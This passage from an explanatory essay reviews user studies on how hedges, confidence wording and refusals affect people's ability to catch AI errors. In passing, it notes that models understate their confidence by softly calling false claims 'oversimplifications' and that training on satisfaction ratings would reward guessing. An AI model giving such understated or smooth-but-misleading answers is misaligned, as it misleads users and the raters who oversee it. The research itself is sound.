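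With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Adding a description of the chosen piece, with no hedge, raised d′ to 0.6 because participants could compare the description with what the helper had asked for. Models seldom include this kind of detail. When Sadi and colleagues left out a fact needed to identify what a question was about, only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%) mentioned that it was missing or gave the model's assumption.

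The fairest comparison for the hedges is therefore the version with descriptions alone. The researchers added hedges to 36 wrong moves and to no right ones. Acceptance of those wrong moves fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which chance could explain. If we count only the hedged moves as the wrong ones, d′ rose from about 0.6 to 1.1 and c fell from about 0.5 to 0.1. Participants became less lenient and also got better at telling right moves from wrong ones. The random hedges in the medical experiment did not improve people's ability to tell right from wrong.

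Participants still accepted a third of the hedged moves. Hedges never appeared on right moves, so someone who knew this would have accepted no hedged moves, but participants had no way to learn it because they received no feedback.

They also enjoyed the better versions less, rating the interaction's smoothness 4.08 out of 5 with the original messages, 3.29 with well-placed hedges and 3.00 with the board visible. A rater who judges a conversation by how smooth it seems could easily prefer the version in which mistakes are harder to see.

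### Hedges placed by the system's own uncertainty

A real system has to place hedges without being told which of its moves are wrong. To test this more realistic case, the researchers used a separate request to have the model assign a probability to each of the 24 pieces. They added a hedge whenever those probabilities were spread out beyond a fixed threshold. This put 29 hedges on wrong moves and 13 on right ones.

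The hedges were only slightly better than random placement at marking wrong moves. Of all the hedges, 69% were on wrong moves, but 64% of all the moves were wrong.

These hedges made participants stricter by about as much as the accurate ones had, with the criterion falling to about 0.1 in both versions. Only the accurate hedges improved sensitivity. Acceptance of wrong moves that carried a hedge fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance. Acceptance of right moves that carried one fell from 87% to 49%, but there were only 13 such moves.

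The paper concludes that such hedges "can do more harm than good". It provides strong evidence that they work less well than perfectly placed hedges, but weak evidence that they are worse than no hedges, because none of the differences from the version with descriptions alone was statistically significant.

The harm from the system's own hedges would also depend on how often the system is right. At the puzzle's accuracy of 36%, the acceptance rates in the table imply that people would reach the correct verdict 56% of the time with descriptions alone and 54% with the system's own hedges. If the system were right 80% of the time and people responded in the same way, the figures would be 71% and 58%. The gap would widen because stricter readers would reject many more right moves. Even perfectly placed hedges would raise the share of correct verdicts only to 72% at that accuracy.

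The puzzle was a hard test of the system's uncertainty estimates. The model's stated probabilities had an AUC of 0.65 over all recorded moves, but 0.50, no better than chance, on the moves that participants saw.

Newer models would have done only somewhat better. The researchers tested a rule that adds a hedge whenever a model's uncertainty is above its median. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, this rule would have hedged 57% to 68% of the wrong moves and 41% to 48% of the right ones, making hedges 1.2 to 1.7 times as common on wrong moves as on right ones. The unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues collected were 2.2 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, but appeared on only a quarter of the wrong answers.

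A model can mistake one thing for another without becoming unsure. When the researchers filled the board with near-identical pieces, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty barely changed. GPT-4.1 often moved most of its probability to a single wrong piece instead of spreading it over the similar ones, and no rule based on the model's uncertainty can flag an error like that.

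### Why good calibration is not enough

A well-calibrated system can still place its hedges badly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing how often a system is wrong from knowing which of its answers are wrong. In its example, a well-calibrated model has an error rate of 25%. To cut that rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its right ones.

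The same arithmetic applies if the model hedges those answers instead. Out of 100 answers, it would hedge about 23 of the 25 wrong ones, but also at least 38 of the 75 right ones. A reader could then trust the plain answers, but would throw away more right answers than wrong ones by rejecting every hedged answer.

Better signals than the puzzle's are available for factual questions. One method samples a model's answers repeatedly and measures how much their meaning varies. The same paper cites an average AUC of 0.79 for this method across 30 combinations of models and tasks, which is a d′ of about 1.1 under the equal-spread assumption. The next problem is conveying that information to the reader in words.

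### Passing a model's confidence to the reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* measured how well models' explanations convey their internal confidence to readers. In its first experiment, 122 people read three models' default explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They couldn't see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

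| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1, compared with about 0.3 for readers. The default explanations conveyed little of the information in that confidence.

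In a second experiment, with 179 other people, each explanation opened with a phrase like "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. People's estimates followed these phrases closely. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" did about as well (an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for long explanations).

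The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For all three models, people's estimates in that subset were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than their estimates with the default explanations.

This analysis simulates calibrated hedging, since no participant saw only wording that matched the model's confidence. A reader who did might learn to give the phrases more weight, so the simulation could understate the benefit. It could also overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to fit the data. However, they report that the results are not particularly sensitive to that choice.

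Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Someone who doubts an answer still has to work out which of the other three options is correct. A grader only needs to notice that the answer is probably wrong, which is easier.

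### Learning how a system uses its hedges

People could learn more from hedges once they have seen how a particular system uses them. Zhou and colleagues tested this in later versions of the game with Marvin, the fictional AI agent. Groups of 25 new participants played 50 rounds each. In each round, they saw Marvin's whole answer, chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves, and then received feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so relying on all of them would give a total score of zero.

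In the calibrated version, every right answer came with a strengthener and every wrong one with a hedge. Participants chose correctly 97% of the time. In the early rounds, they relied on 94% of the strengthened answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, those figures were 99% and nearly 1%. People can evidently use hedges to catch almost all wrong answers when the hedges are always accurate and feedback is immediate.

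In two other versions, Marvin's wording was misleading for five answers in the first 20 rounds. These were wrong answers with strengtheners in the overconfident version and right answers with hedges in the underconfident version. In the last 30 rounds of both versions, the wording matched whether the answer was right.

| Version | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
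| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The low scores in the first 20 rounds are unsurprising, since anyone who followed the wording would get five rounds wrong and score 75%. The later rounds are more informative because following the wording there would give a perfect score. Participants who had seen early underconfidence recovered completely, but those who had seen early overconfidence did not.

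The lasting damage probably came more from rejecting right answers than from accepting wrong ones. Participants in the overconfident version relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, versus 3% in what seems to be the calibrated version. If that 9% rate held in the last 30 rounds and half of those answers were wrong, each participant accepted one or two wrong answers and needlessly looked up about three right ones.

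Such caution is understandable, because a third of the strengthened answers in the first 20 rounds had been wrong. People similarly lost faith in the confident witness who made an unrelated mistake. But the caution still lost people points in this game, because relying on a strengthened answer gained points on average, even in those early rounds.

These scores somewhat overstate how well people do. To exclude participants who weren't trying, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20%, which would also remove anyone who tried but never learned what the phrases meant. Real hedges are also much less reliable than Marvin's. More than a third of the hedged answers that Sadi and colleagues collected were right. Chatbot users also rarely find out straight away whether an answer was correct.

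### Relying on an answer and grading it

Marvin's players chose whether to rely on an answer, which is a different decision from judging whether it is right. Someone who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right might sensibly check it before a medical decision but rely on it in a pub quiz. A grader who has to mark the answer right or wrong should pass it in both cases.

The experiment with matched wording comes closer to grading, because participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The puzzle study included both kinds of measure. Its acceptance rates describe what people intended to do next, and asking the worker to explain a move doesn't necessarily mean judging it wrong. But the ratings of correctness point the same way. The average gap between right and wrong moves was 16.8 points out of 100 with descriptions alone, 27.7 with well-placed hedges and 8.8 with the system's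 own hedges. (The increase from 16.8 to 27.7 was not statistically significant.)

A hedge may help someone who can look things up more than it helps a grader who can't. When a hedged answer is right, a user who checks it loses only the time spent checking, while a grader who rejects it because of the hedge makes a mistake.

### When the hedge falls on the correction

When a model is correcting an error in the user's question, a hedge makes the true statement sound doubtful. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this effect on 300 online participants who spoke English, German or Chinese. They rated the accuracy of a false statement, read a model's reply to a student who had repeated the statement while asking for search terms, and then rated the statement again.

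Some replies explicitly called the statement false. Others corrected it only indirectly, for example with a hedge, a qualifier or a remark that the claim "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". A third group affirmed the statement and then corrected it indirectly, and a fourth only affirmed it.

| Language group | Rated the false statement inaccurate after an indirect correction | After an explicit one |
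|---|---|---|
| English | 28.7% | 46.7% |
| German | 28.6% | 43.8% |

For English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably moved ratings in the right direction. Chinese speakers' ratings changed significantly only after replies that affirmed the statement and then corrected it indirectly. Speakers of different languages may read indirect corrections differently, but the Chinese speakers also had more education, which may explain some of the difference. If the groups were of equal size, only about 25 people in each language saw each kind of reply, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

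The replies came from real models and may have differed in ways other than directness. Even the explicit corrections failed more often than they worked. The models' replies to requests like these averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any correction, so readers could easily have missed the correction.

Calibrated hedging also means leaving hedges out when confidence is high. When asked directly, the models in this study often identified false statements that they failed to correct in a reply to a student or professor. If a model has high confidence that a statement is false but politely calls it "an oversimplification", the reply understates that confidence, and readers may reasonably conclude that the statement is mostly true.

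### Do unhedged errors become more believable?

If a system hedges some of its answers, readers may assume that the rest are correct. That would be a serious problem, because about three-quarters of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected contained no hedge.

A rough calculation shows how much the assumption would have to affect people to cancel the benefit of hedging. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and hedges 25 of them, and people accept 59% of the unhedged answers and 34% of the hedged ones, as in the best case from the puzzle study. The hedges then reduce the number of accepted errors from 59 to about 53. The total would return to 59 if the assumption made people about 8 percentage points more likely to accept the 75 unhedged answers. If the model hedged half of its wrong answers, the increase would have to be 25 points.

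The available comparisons don't show a rise of that size. The table gives the share of unhedged wrong answers that people accepted, with and without hedges on other answers. The first two rows come from the medical experiment and the last two from the puzzle study.

| Hedges on other answers | Accepted without those hedges | Accepted with them |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal, placed at random | 67% | 67% |
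| First-person, placed at random | 67% | 56% |
| Placed only on wrong moves | 51% | 37% |
| Placed by the system's own uncertainty | 56% | 62% |

Acceptance of unhedged errors rose only in the last row. The paper reports no significance test for that change, and a difference of six points between two groups of 42 people could easily be due to chance. Acceptance fell in the second and third rows, perhaps because the hedges made people doubt the whole system. The puzzle ratings partly support this explanation. Unhedged wrong moves sounded less confident in both hedged versions than in the version with descriptions alone, but acceptance fell in only one of them.

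A refusal is a stronger signal of doubt than a hedge. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals make a system's other answers more credible. Each of their 599 participants saw replies to 18 questions, and none, two or four of those replies were refusals. Participants rated the accuracy of the remaining answers, half of which were wrong, from 1 to 5.

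Refusals changed neither the average rating (p = 0.79) nor the rating gap between right and wrong answers, which was about 0.8 points. Participants didn't seem to infer that a system that sometimes refuses is more careful when it does answer.

Readers in this experiment were right not to trust the remaining answers more because of the refusals. The researchers rotated the refusals across questions, so the remaining answers were no more accurate. If a real system refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong, its other answers would deserve more trust, and readers who ignored the refusals would trust those answers too little. The replies also appeared in random order, so the experiment couldn't test whether people become more trusting immediately after a refusal.

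Nahar and colleagues also asked participants how satisfied they were with each reply. Participants preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when refusals were infrequent, but made no significant difference when they were frequent. Training a model on these satisfaction ratings would reward it for guessing, even though the raters could partly tell that the guesses were wrong.

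Unhedged errors are a problem even if hedges elsewhere don't make them more believable. In the calculation above, where people's reaction to unhedged answers stays the same, about 44 of the 53 accepted errors contain no hedge. Someone who checks only the hedged answers would check none of those 44.
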